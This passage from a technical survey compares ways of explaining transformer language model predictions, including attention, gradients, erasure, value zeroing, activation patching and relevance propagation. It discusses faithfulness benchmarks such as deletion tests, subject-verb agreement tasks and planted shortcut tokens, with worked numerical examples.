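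The effect of deleting a token depends on how its content differs from the head's average. A token with a large weight and no content therefore has a large effect, while one whose content equals the average has none, however much it contributes to the output. The sign of the effect also matters, because removing token 1 raises the output and removing token 3 lowers it. A researcher looking for the token that most supports the output picks token 3, while one ranking by absolute effect picks token 1.

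Zeroing a token's embedding gives different results again, because it sets the token's value and score to zero, and the softmax still gives a score of zero a positive weight. With the scores used earlier (1.95, 0.69 and 0), zeroing token 1, 2 or 3 changes the output to 0.50, 0.30 or 0.07 respectively. The sink still has the largest effect, but only slightly, at 0.23 against 0.20 for token 3. Adding the same constant to all three scores would change these results but not the attention weights, so an attention map does not contain enough information to predict them.

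*Value zeroing* removes a token's content while leaving the attention weights unchanged. It sets the token's value vector to zero in every head of one layer, then recomputes that layer's output through the residual path, normalisation and feed-forward network. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that changing the input vector instead would also change the token's query and key, and therefore the attention weights. The experiment would then no longer measure how the original network mixed its tokens.

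Zeroing each token's value in turn gives the three-token head outputs of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.07. The output falls by 0.07, 0 and 0.20, which are exactly the tokens' contributions, and the sink no longer looks important. The score in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* instead compares whole output vectors by cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point the same way. Computed over both coordinates of this head, the score is about 0.005, 0.59 and 0.05. It is highest for token 2, as is norm-weighted attention.

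An estimate of what would happen if a word were missing from a prompt needs to include the redistribution of attention, because the real network would redistribute its attention. But the redistribution interferes with finding out where the content of the existing output came from.

### Activation patching

Activation patching, as in the test on the treaty sentence, replaces an activation with a real one from another run, so the experimenter does not have to choose a value to represent absence. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call the run on the original prompt the clean run and the run on the altered prompt the corrupted run. In their example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" (correct answer "Paris") and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in" (correct answer "Rome"). The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt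 but replaces one activation with its value from the clean run.

The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda normalise it so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the patch recovers 3.5 of the 7-point gap, an effect of 0.5. They prefer the logit difference to the probability of "Paris" because the probability may not reveal components that work against the right answer. If that probability is already near zero in the corrupted run, a patch can barely lower it further.

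The corrupted prompt serves the same purpose as the baseline in integrated gradients. Researchers create it either by swapping the key words for related ones, as in the Colosseum example, or by adding strong random noise to their embeddings. Zhang and Nanda tested both methods on the language model GPT-2 XL, restoring the output of feed-forward layers at the last word of the subject. Noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as word swaps did. They recommend swaps because the model then processes an ordinary sentence.

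*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also patches in the opposite direction, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how far the logit difference falls. This tests whether the network needs the component, while restoring a clean activation tests whether the component is enough to bring back the answer. The results can conflict. If two heads carry the same information, for example, restoring either one may bring back the answer, but corrupting only one may not lower the logit difference.

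For the three-token head, suppose the corrupted text replaces token 3 with a word of opposite meaning, whose value is (−2, 0). Inserting that value into the clean run, with the weights unchanged, lowers the output from 0.27 to −0.13. This fall of 0.40 is twice the contribution of token 3, because the patch reverses the token's value instead of removing it as value zeroing does. Patching in a near-synonym with a value of (1.9, 0) would lower the output by only 0.01. Tokens 1 and 2 are the same in both texts, so patching them has no effect, however much they contribute to the output.

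### Several answers from one head

| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Largest in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Token 1 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Token 2 |
| Length of the gradient, or SmoothGrad, weights fixed | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Token 1 |
| Gradient times input, weights fixed | 0.07 | 0 | 0.20 | Token 3 |
| Gradient times input, weights free | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.20 | Token 3 |
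| Integrated gradients, weights fixed | 0.07 | 0 | 0.20 | Token 3 |
| Integrated gradients, weights free | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.41 | Token 3 |
| Fall in output after deletion | −0.40 | −0.07 | 0.19 | Token 1 |
| Fall in output after zeroing the embedding | −0.23 | −0.03 | 0.20 | Token 1 |
| Fall in output after value zeroing | 0.07 | 0 | 0.20 | Token 3 |
| Fall in output after patching token 3's value | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Token 3 |

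Each of the three tokens comes first by some measure, even though this head has no other layers, every number is known, and all the calculations are correct. The methods measure different things: how the head divides its weight, how much content it moves, where the output came from, what the output would be if a token were missing, and which content separates two texts. A disagreement between attention and one of the other scores in a large model therefore does not by itself show that either is wrong.

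The choice of standard can also decide which method wins a comparison. If the standard were deletion ranked by absolute effect, raw attention would pass here because it ranks token 1 highest, and the contribution score would fail. Using value zeroing as the standard would reverse both results.

### What each method costs

A forward pass runs the network from input to output. A backward pass then computes the gradient of one output with respect to every input and activation at once. The amounts of compute given below are for one text of n tokens and one output.

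| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw or norm-weighted attention, rollout | 1 | 0 |
| Attention times gradient, gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad with k noisy copies | k | k |
| Integrated gradients with m points | m | m |
| Erasure of each token in turn | n + 1 | 0 |
| Value zeroing in every layer | about n + 1 | 0 |
| Activation patching of C components | C + 2 | 0 |

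For a text of 200 tokens, gradient times input needs one forward and one backward pass, integrated gradients with 100 points needs 100 of each, and leave-one-out erasure needs 201 forward passes. Averaging over plausible replacement words multiplies the computation for erasure by the number of words tried. Patching each of the 144 heads in BERT-base takes 146 forward passes, but patching each head separately at every position takes 28,802.

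Gradients need more computation relative to erasure when the output is a long answer. Explaining each word of the answer separately with gradients takes one backward pass per word. A single erasure run measures one token's effect on every word, because a forward pass over the prompt and the finished answer gives the probabilities of all the answer's words. To reduce the computation needed for patching, researchers often screen the components first with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate many patching effects at once.

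## Tests that remove tokens and watch the output

Erasure can score tokens, and researchers also use it to test the scores from other methods. To do this, they rank an input's tokens by attention or gradient, remove the highest-ranked ones and measure how much the output changes.

### Two rankings marked by hand

Many of these tests use two scores that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 with the ERASER benchmark. Both depend on p, the probability the model gives to its original prediction:

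comprehensiveness = average over k of [p(full text) − p(text without the top k%)]

sufficiency = average over k of [p(full text) − p(top k% alone)]

Liu and colleagues average over k = 5, 10, 20 and 50. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Despite its name, sufficiency is low when the top tokens alone keep p close to its original value.

A deletion curve plots p as tokens are removed one by one, starting with the highest ranked. An insertion curve plots p as tokens are added to a blank text in the same order. A good ranking has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

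A hypothetical classifier gives each word in a review a number, adds the numbers and uses the logistic function to turn the total into a probability, p, that the review is positive. In "a slow but superb film", "superb" counts +3, "slow" counts −1 and the other words count 0, so the total is 2 and p is 0.88. One method ranks "superb" first and "slow" second, and another reverses them.

| Words removed | p, "superb" ranked first | p, "slow" ranked first |
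|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Top word | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Top two words | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaged over k = 1 and k = 2, comprehensiveness is (0.61 + 0.38)/2, or about 0.50, for the first ranking and (−0.07 + 0.38)/2, or about 0.15, for the second. Their sufficiency scores are −0.04 and 0.31. The first is negative because the classifier is more confident given "superb" alone than given the full review. Removing the other three words leaves p at 0.50, so the areas under the complete deletion curves are 0.49 and 0.63. The first ranking does better on every score, but the two deletion curves differ only at the first step.

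A rank correlation compares a method's ranking of all the tokens with their ranking by leave-one-out effect, usually ignoring the effect's sign. Kendall's τ is the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. Random rankings agree on about half, which gives a τ near 0.

### The tests of 2019

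Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained recurrent networks with a single attention layer on tasks such as sentiment classification, diagnosis from hospital notes and question answering. For each test input, they compared the attention weights with the size of each word's gradient, computed with the attention weights held constant, and with each word's leave-one-out effect. The table gives the average τ for four datasets, with a range where the average differed between predicted classes.

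| Dataset | Attention and gradients, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, words processed separately | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Hockey and baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

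In the recurrent networks, attention and gradients agreed on about 70% of word pairs at best for the film reviews, and on little more than half for the sports posts. Noise in the reference measures cannot explain all of this disagreement, because gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed better with each other. Their τ was on average more than 0.2 higher than that between attention and leave-one-out effects.

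Agreement was much higher in a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Much of the disagreement therefore probably arises because a recurrent network mixes neighbouring words into each vector.

Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights. For one negative film review, the trained network gave the most weight to "waste", suggesting that this word was responsible for the verdict. They found different weights that emphasised "was" and left the output unchanged at 0.01, and concluded that highlighting either word as the reason would be misleading.

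Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the experiment with substituted weights detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them. A trained network uses the same parameters for every input, so weights chosen for one review may be ones that no trained network would produce. The objection weakens that experiment but not the leave-one-out correlations, for which the network computed its own weights.

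Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of what earlier layers had mixed into them. Their main classifiers applied attention to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences of a document. They set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and reran the classification layer.

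Serrano and Smith found that removing the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were close in size. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. This surprised them because these classifiers typically spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer.

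They then removed vectors from the top of a ranking until the decision flipped, which a good ranking should achieve in few steps. Attention often needed fewer steps than a random order, but in many cases clearly more than an order based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the sixteen models whose encoder mixed context into the vectors, the gradient order found a smaller decision-flipping set than attention did on more than half of the test documents. Even the gradient order may not have been the best possible ranking, because finding the smallest set would have required trying every subset.

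### Checking the sign

A correlation with absolute effects does not show whether a word supports or opposes a prediction. Liu and colleagues' faithfulness violation test checks this for the top-scored token by looking at the sign of its effect. The table gives their averages for simpler attention models and for two transformers that answer questions about images.

| Method | Violations, simpler models | Violations, transformers | Comprehensiveness, transformers | Rank correlation, transformers |
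|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 43% | 47% | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | 31% | 45% | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 24% | 42% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Rollout | – | 43% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Gradient times input | 12% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 10% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Attention times gradient, last layer | 7% | 29% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Attention times gradient, all layers | – | 21% | 0.32 | 0.43 |

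Raw attention, norm-weighted attention and rollout did hardly better than random scores on the transformers. None of them can produce a negative score, but this cannot be the only problem, since gradient times input can produce negative scores and still failed half the time. Attention times gradient over all layers did best on all three measures, though it still got the sign wrong for one input in five.

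The measures rank the other methods differently. Raw attention comes second by rank correlation, far ahead of norm-weighted attention, but norm-weighted attention has slightly higher comprehensiveness. Liu and colleagues also found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency were almost the same for inputs that failed the sign test as for those that passed. These scores average over as much as half of the text, so a mistake about the top token can disappear in the average. In the worked example, ranking "slow" first makes no difference once both words are removed.

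### How much text the test keeps

Attention did poorly when Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, compared ten methods on six text-generating language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their own method, also called Noiser, adds noise to one token's embedding at a time, too little to change the predicted word, and measures how far that word's probability falls. They report the logarithm of the ratio of each method's score to the score of random attributions, so 0 means no better than random.

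On prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport LeBron James plays, last-layer attention scored −0.04 on average and rollout −0.03, compared with 0.46 for erasure, 0.59 for gradient times input and 1.81 for Noiser. When the models continued Wikipedia texts, the averages rose to 0.26 for attention and 0.16 for rollout, but gradient times input averaged 2.04 and Noiser 5.58.

These results depend on "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft comprehensiveness reverses the probabilities, so it usually removes high-scored tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that a method with higher average scores therefore keeps more text in the sufficiency test, whether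 or not it ranks the words well. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept about 80 words and last-layer attention kept about 17. Random scores then beat attention on soft sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.052.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 for three words keep 37% of the words on average. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 53%. The ranking of the words by score does not change. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

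On film reviews, attention scored below the gradient methods on soft sufficiency before the correction (0.052 against 0.086 to 0.089), but above them afterwards on both Llama and Mistral. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used the uncorrected scores, on other texts and mostly other models, so their comparison is weak evidence that gradients are more faithful than attention.

Averaged over five datasets, attention's corrected sufficiency was 0.49 on one model and 0.46 on the other, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores. Its corrected comprehensiveness was about the same as for random scores. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, attention had the highest sufficiency of the eight methods tested and the second-highest comprehensiveness.

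Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion on three classification tasks and recorded how often the prediction changed. The same last-layer attention ranked first on Mistral and third on Llama. Attention can therefore look no better than chance when a test removes tokens at random in proportion to their scores, but better than most of its rivals when the test removes the highest-scoring tokens first.

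### What replaces a removed token

Most language models are unfamiliar with text that has tokens missing, which can distort any erasure test. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the effect of removing a token is meaningful only if the model's training included such text. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B to restore masked tokens, so its training inputs contain masks throughout. This solves the problem for models trained the same way, but it doesn't help anyone testing attention in an existing model trained without masking.

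For existing models, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each explanation with random sets of tokens. They keep the top 20% of tokens, remove the others and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

retention = [s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)] / [s(full text) − s(empty input)]

In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. "Gorgeous" and "seductive" alone give 0.72 and an empty input gives 0.50, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. The random sets damage the text equally, so the damage should affect both sides of the comparison.

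Basu and Chakraborty tested attention, averaged over all layers and heads, and a gradient method on seven language models and four English tasks. They did not test methods that learn how much weight to give each head. When they kept only the tokens each explanation chose and deleted the rest, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50%, meaning the explanation did worse than random tokens. Only 4 of those 18 used attention. The gradient method sometimes chose the opening "a" of a review and ignored the adjectives.

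They also tried filling the gaps with text from other examples, which keeps the input looking natural. For Llama-3.2-3B, on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, this changed which method won:

| How the test treats the other tokens | Win rate of attention | Win rate of gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 86% | 84% |
| Replaces them with other text | 43% | 83% |

Comparing with random tokens therefore does not remove all the effects of the replacement. Filler can add its own evidence, which an explanation's tokens have to outweigh. Liu and colleagues averaged three ways of removing tokens, but an average of 86% and 43% would hide the disagreement between them. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting each result separately and trusting a conclusion more when the results agree. The two results were close for Qwen 2.5-7B on the same task, where attention won 77%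 of comparisons when tokens were deleted and 78% when they were replaced.

Such large differences were rare. Across the three short-text tasks, the median gap for attention was 1.7 percentage points. On long film reviews, attention usually did better with replacement than with deletion, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very unnatural text. Mask tokens were a poor choice for GPT-2, where attention's win rate on short reviews was 60% with deletion and 13% with masks.

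### Tokens that stand in for each other

Redundant evidence may partly explain why Serrano and Smith could remove the sentence with the most attention without changing most decisions. For example, a question about sport might mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

Removing tokens cumulatively solves part of this problem, because the effect appears once the last redundant sentence is removed. But the result still depends on the order of removal, and testing every possible set soon becomes impossible as the number of tokens or sentences grows. Ten sentences have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and 100 words have more than 10³⁰.

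Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a token's effect over all the orders in which tokens could be added. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" at least once and 0 otherwise, and the review contains it twice. Both leave-one-out effects are 0, but each copy has a Shapley value of 0.5 because it is added before the other copy in half of all orders.

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) avoids running the model on so many sets of tokens by replacing the model's output with quantities computed from attention times gradient. In one version, the value of a set is the sum of its tokens' scores. Each token's Shapley value then equals its own score, so the calculation cannot correct for redundancy that the original scores missed.

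### Do erasure methods have an advantage?

When explanations are judged by how much the output changes after tokens are removed, a method that measures such changes directly should do well whether or not it explains the model better. Huang and Chan make this point about value zeroing. They expect it to be close to the best possible method when a deletion test records changes in probability, but further from the best when the test counts changed predictions, as theirs did. In their test, value zeroing still came first on Llama, but attention beat it on Mistral.

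*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested leave-one-out itself in this way. The paper is mainly about layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant. One variant, AttnLRP, divides the relevance of a head's output equally between the attention weights and the value vectors. The other, CP-LRP, follows Ali and colleagues in treating the weights as constants, so all the relevance passes through the values.

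You et al. applied these methods to BERT classifiers for short review sentences (SST) and full-length reviews (IMDB). They correlated each method's scores with leave-one-out effects. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and took the difference between the two results. A larger difference means the method better separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

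| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Separation, SST | Separation, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Rollout had almost no correlation with leave-one-out, although it separated the tokens better than integrated gradients did. CP-LRP agreed best with leave-one-out. This is surprising because CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, whereas You and colleagues removed tokens by blocking attention to them, which lets the network redistribute its attention. They suggest that AttnLRP's linear approximation of the softmax is too inaccurate for an effect as large as removing a token. Treating the weights as constants helped most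 in the middle and later layers.

AttnLRP's equal division also has the problem that relevance depends on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues illustrate with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies the first two numbers first, the rule gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the relevances are 12, 6 and 6, although the function is the same. The leave-one-out effect of each number is 24 in both cases, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

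Even so, both variants separated tokens better than leave-one-out did, narrowly on SST and by a factor of two on IMDB. An erasure method therefore does not always score best on an erasure test. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one token while all the others remain, whereas the separation test removes many together. The gap may be larger on IMDB because a long review is more likely to repeat its verdict, so deleting one statement of it changes little.

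## Tasks where the relevant tokens are known in advance

To avoid the problems of removing tokens, some researchers choose a task where they already know which tokens contain the answer. In one design, grammar determines the relevant tokens, as when the subject of a sentence makes its verb singular or plural. In another, the experimenter plants the evidence, for example by adding a made-up word to every positive review in the training data. In both designs, a low score for the relevant tokens is a mistake only if the model used them.

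### Evidence fixed by grammar

After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be "is", because the subject is "key". "Cabinets" is an attractor, a noun of the opposite number between the subject and its verb. A model that relied on the nearest noun would choose "are", so a correct answer rules out that shortcut. This is a good reason to test explanations only on sentences the model gets right.

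A text can contain relevant tokens besides the one labelled as the correct answer. In "these keys to the cabinet", both "these" and "keys" point to a plural verb. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) studied short biographies in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* Each biography has two to six words that reveal a person's gender, any of which could be enough to predict the final pronoun. They replaced the value vector of one clue at a time with the corresponding vector from a version of the text with the opposite gender, and measured how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. BERT relied mostly on the first clue and GPT-2 mostly on the last. A benchmark that labelled the first clue as the correct answer would therefore have penalised a faithful explanation of GPT-2.

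Amirzadeh and colleagues also measured how much each clue contributed to the vector from which the model predicts the pronoun. Value zeroing showed the same pattern as their patching experiment. Norm-weighted attention did too in BERT, but they did not compute it for GPT-2. Raw attention and rollout showed no consistent pattern.

Intervening on the subject is the most direct way to check that a model uses it. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports that patching the subject noun in a language model's early layers switches the predicted verb to match the new noun. By the middle layers, other positions have received information from the subject, so a later head could get the subject's grammatical number from one of those positions instead.

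*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a stricter check on transformers with two layers and one head per layer. The training sentences followed a template that made the subject the only clue to the verb. Blocking the second layer's attention from the verb position to the subject cut accuracy to about 50%, which is chance, in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the first layer carried some of the information, and accuracy collapsed only when both layers were blocked. For the other three models, a second-layer heat map that highlighted the subject would have been faithful.

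### Rollout on verb-number prediction

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and attention flow on this task in 2020. They trained an encoder with six layers of eight heads to predict a verb's number from the words before it, and it was right 96% of the time. For 2,000 test sentences, they measured each token's leave-one-out effect on the probability of the correct answer by replacing the token with an "unknown word" token, a measure they called blank-out. The table gives each attention score's average rank correlation with blank-out and with input gradients. The attention scores come from the classification token's row.

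| Layer | Raw, blank-out | Rollout, blank-out | Flow, blank-out | Raw, gradients | Rollout, gradients | Flow, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

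Raw attention in the first layer, where the vectors do not yet mix several words, correlated with blank-out scores almost as well as rollout did in the last layer (0.69 and 0.71). Its correlation fell sharply after the first layer, and above the third layer the raw weights were nearly uniform in the examples that Abnar and Zuidema plotted. Rollout and flow, which account for the mixing, improved with depth. The correlations with blank-out also varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of up to 0.52 for raw attention and 0.29 for rollout and flow.

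These figures do not show how often each method ranked the subject first. Abnar and Zuidema used the grammar only to interpret individual sentences. The model got one of these sentences wrong, and rollout and flow both gave a high score to a plural noun in it that was not the verb's subject. Making that noun singular reversed the model's answer. Both methods had correctly identified the source of the error, but a test that rewarded highlighting the subject would have penalized them.

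Rollout and flow lost nearly all of their advantage over raw attention when Abnar and Zuidema tested them on film reviews. Across 100 reviews, the correlations with gradients at the last layer of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Rollout also failed on grammatical agreement in BERT. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another, such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne" with "do" masked. BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, but its rollout scores had a correlation of −0.10 with blank-out, compared with 0.71 in the small encoder. In BERT, the correlation with blank-out was 0.11 for gradient times input, 0.19 for norm-weighted attention combined across layers with rollout, and 0.26 for value-zeroing scores combined the same way.

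In single layers, raw attention gave the deciding word less weight than random scores did, while norm-weighted attention did much better. Attention sinks are a likely reason. In one example, the attention-based scores concentrated on BERT's classification token, which had no role in the task. The small encoder did use that token to make its prediction.

### The 2025 agreement benchmark

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, built a larger benchmark from about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences, each with one to four attractors. They used a grammatical parser to identify each verb's subject. BERT received the whole sentence with the verb masked, while GPT-2 and Llama-3 received only the words before the verb. They used each method to explain the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms,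 and counted only correct predictions.

The five methods did not include attention scores. Arras and colleagues left out rollout and similar methods because earlier comparisons had found them inferior and because they typically don't depend on which word the model predicts. The benchmark therefore gives no direct evidence about attention, though it shows how much the ranking of the five methods depends on the model.

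Two of the five methods were gradient times input and the length of the gradient. Two others were AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the variants of layer-wise relevance propagation that You and colleagues compared. Arras and colleagues call CP-LRP just LRP. The fifth, ALTI-Logit, splits the logit into contributions from attention and feed-forward blocks. It traces the attention contributions back to input tokens but leaves the feed-forward contributions at the position where the prediction is made.

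The table shows how often the subject was among a method's two highest-scored tokens.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| CP-LRP | 68.8% | 56.0% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 64.1% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Gradient length | 77.5% | 55.5% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
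| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 21.2% | 26.2% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 8.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

AttnLRP did best on Llama-3 and BERT-large and tied with gradient length on BERT-base, while ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2. Gradient length was hardly better than chance on Llama-3. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between model families. Percentages in different columns are not directly comparable, because the subject was easier to find by chance in GPT-2's inputs, which averaged 11 tokens, than in BERT's, which averaged 30.

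Two other measures, the average of one divided by the subject's rank and the subject's share of all positive scores, gave broadly similar rankings, but a fourth did not. It counted the subject as correct if its score was positive, and each other token as correct if its score was zero or negative. Random scores got 50% on this measure, and AttnLRP got only 38% on BERT-base. Arras and colleagues rejected the assumption that only the subject should have a positive score, since a method can identify the subject as most important and still give other words positive scores.

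The benchmark also corrected an earlier benchmark's reference answers, which had marked the first subject in each sentence even when it belonged to another verb. The correction raised ALTI-Logit's average reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81, an increase twice as large as ALTI-Logit's lead over the next-best method.

### Evidence planted by the experimenter

When experimenters plant evidence in the data, they know where the relevant token is but cannot assume that the model relies on it. Suppose every positive review in the training data contains the made-up word "zorp". A model could classify the reviews by words like "superb" and "dull" without using "zorp", and an explanation that assigned no importance to "zorp" would then be correct.

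Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this weakness in earlier image benchmarks. One came from Yang's (2019) *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, which used images and models with known relative feature importance. Zhou and colleagues objected that a model trained to recognise backgrounds could rely on the background alone, even if a foreground object also predicted the label.

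They solved this by giving 12,000 beer reviews random labels, so that nothing the reviewers had written predicted the label. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Their model was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles, because a model that ignored them would be right only about half the time.

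The same reasoning applies when the labels are only partly random. If each binary label stays the same with probability r and otherwise flips, a model that ignores the planted evidence has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.8, only accuracy reliably above 80% shows that the model used the evidence.

The articles were the only words that predicted the label, but they received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3% of the attention.

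Zhou and colleagues then tested whether attention could separate useful articles from useless ones. They matched the articles in one half of each review to the review's label and replaced those in the other half with a single article chosen at random. All the models again exceeded 97% accuracy.

| Position of the useful articles | Attention on useful articles | Attention on useless articles | Attention on other words |
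|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 15.9% | 5.9% | 78.2% |
| Second half | 12.0% | 12.6% | 75.4% |

Each group of articles made up about 4% of the words. When the useful ones came second, the useless ones received slightly more attention. When the useful ones came first, one model attended almost exclusively to them, but the other runs did not show this pattern. The standard deviation between runs was 25.7 percentage points, larger than the average.

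These results are strong evidence against using this model's heat maps to find important words. They are weaker evidence about transformers, because Zhou and colleagues tested a recurrent network with one attention layer. The network's vector for "beer" in "the beer" also contains information about "the", so the model could have used "the" by attending to "beer". Jain and Wallace's recurrent networks probably mixed information between words in the same way.

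Sarpong and Commey point out that text suits planted evidence because many real shortcuts are single words or fixed phrases that an experimenter can insert and verify. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues inserted special tokens into reviews and online comments and set the label by a rule. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another "negative". In harder versions, a token counted only if a second was also present, or the order of two tokens determined the label.

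To check that the model relied on the planted tokens, Bastings and colleagues tested models on new texts labelled by the rule. As expected, models trained on the altered data were almost perfect, scoring at least 99.7%, while those trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The study compared gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the effects of removing random sets of words), but did not test attention. Some popular versions of these methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts.

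A model may also use planted evidence only some of the time. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names were in about 0.3% of the training reviews. Inserting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor into negative ones cut it from 70% to 33%. The model still classified many of these reviews correctly, so an explanation that ranked the name first would not always be correct. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

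Attention did reflect the shortcut in one late-layer head of this model. Eshuijs and colleagues patched individual components using a run in which a neutral name replaced the actor's. This head had the largest direct effect on the label, and it attended more to the shortcut names than to random ones. But they found it by patching, and attention maps alone would not have shown which of the model's 144 heads to examine.

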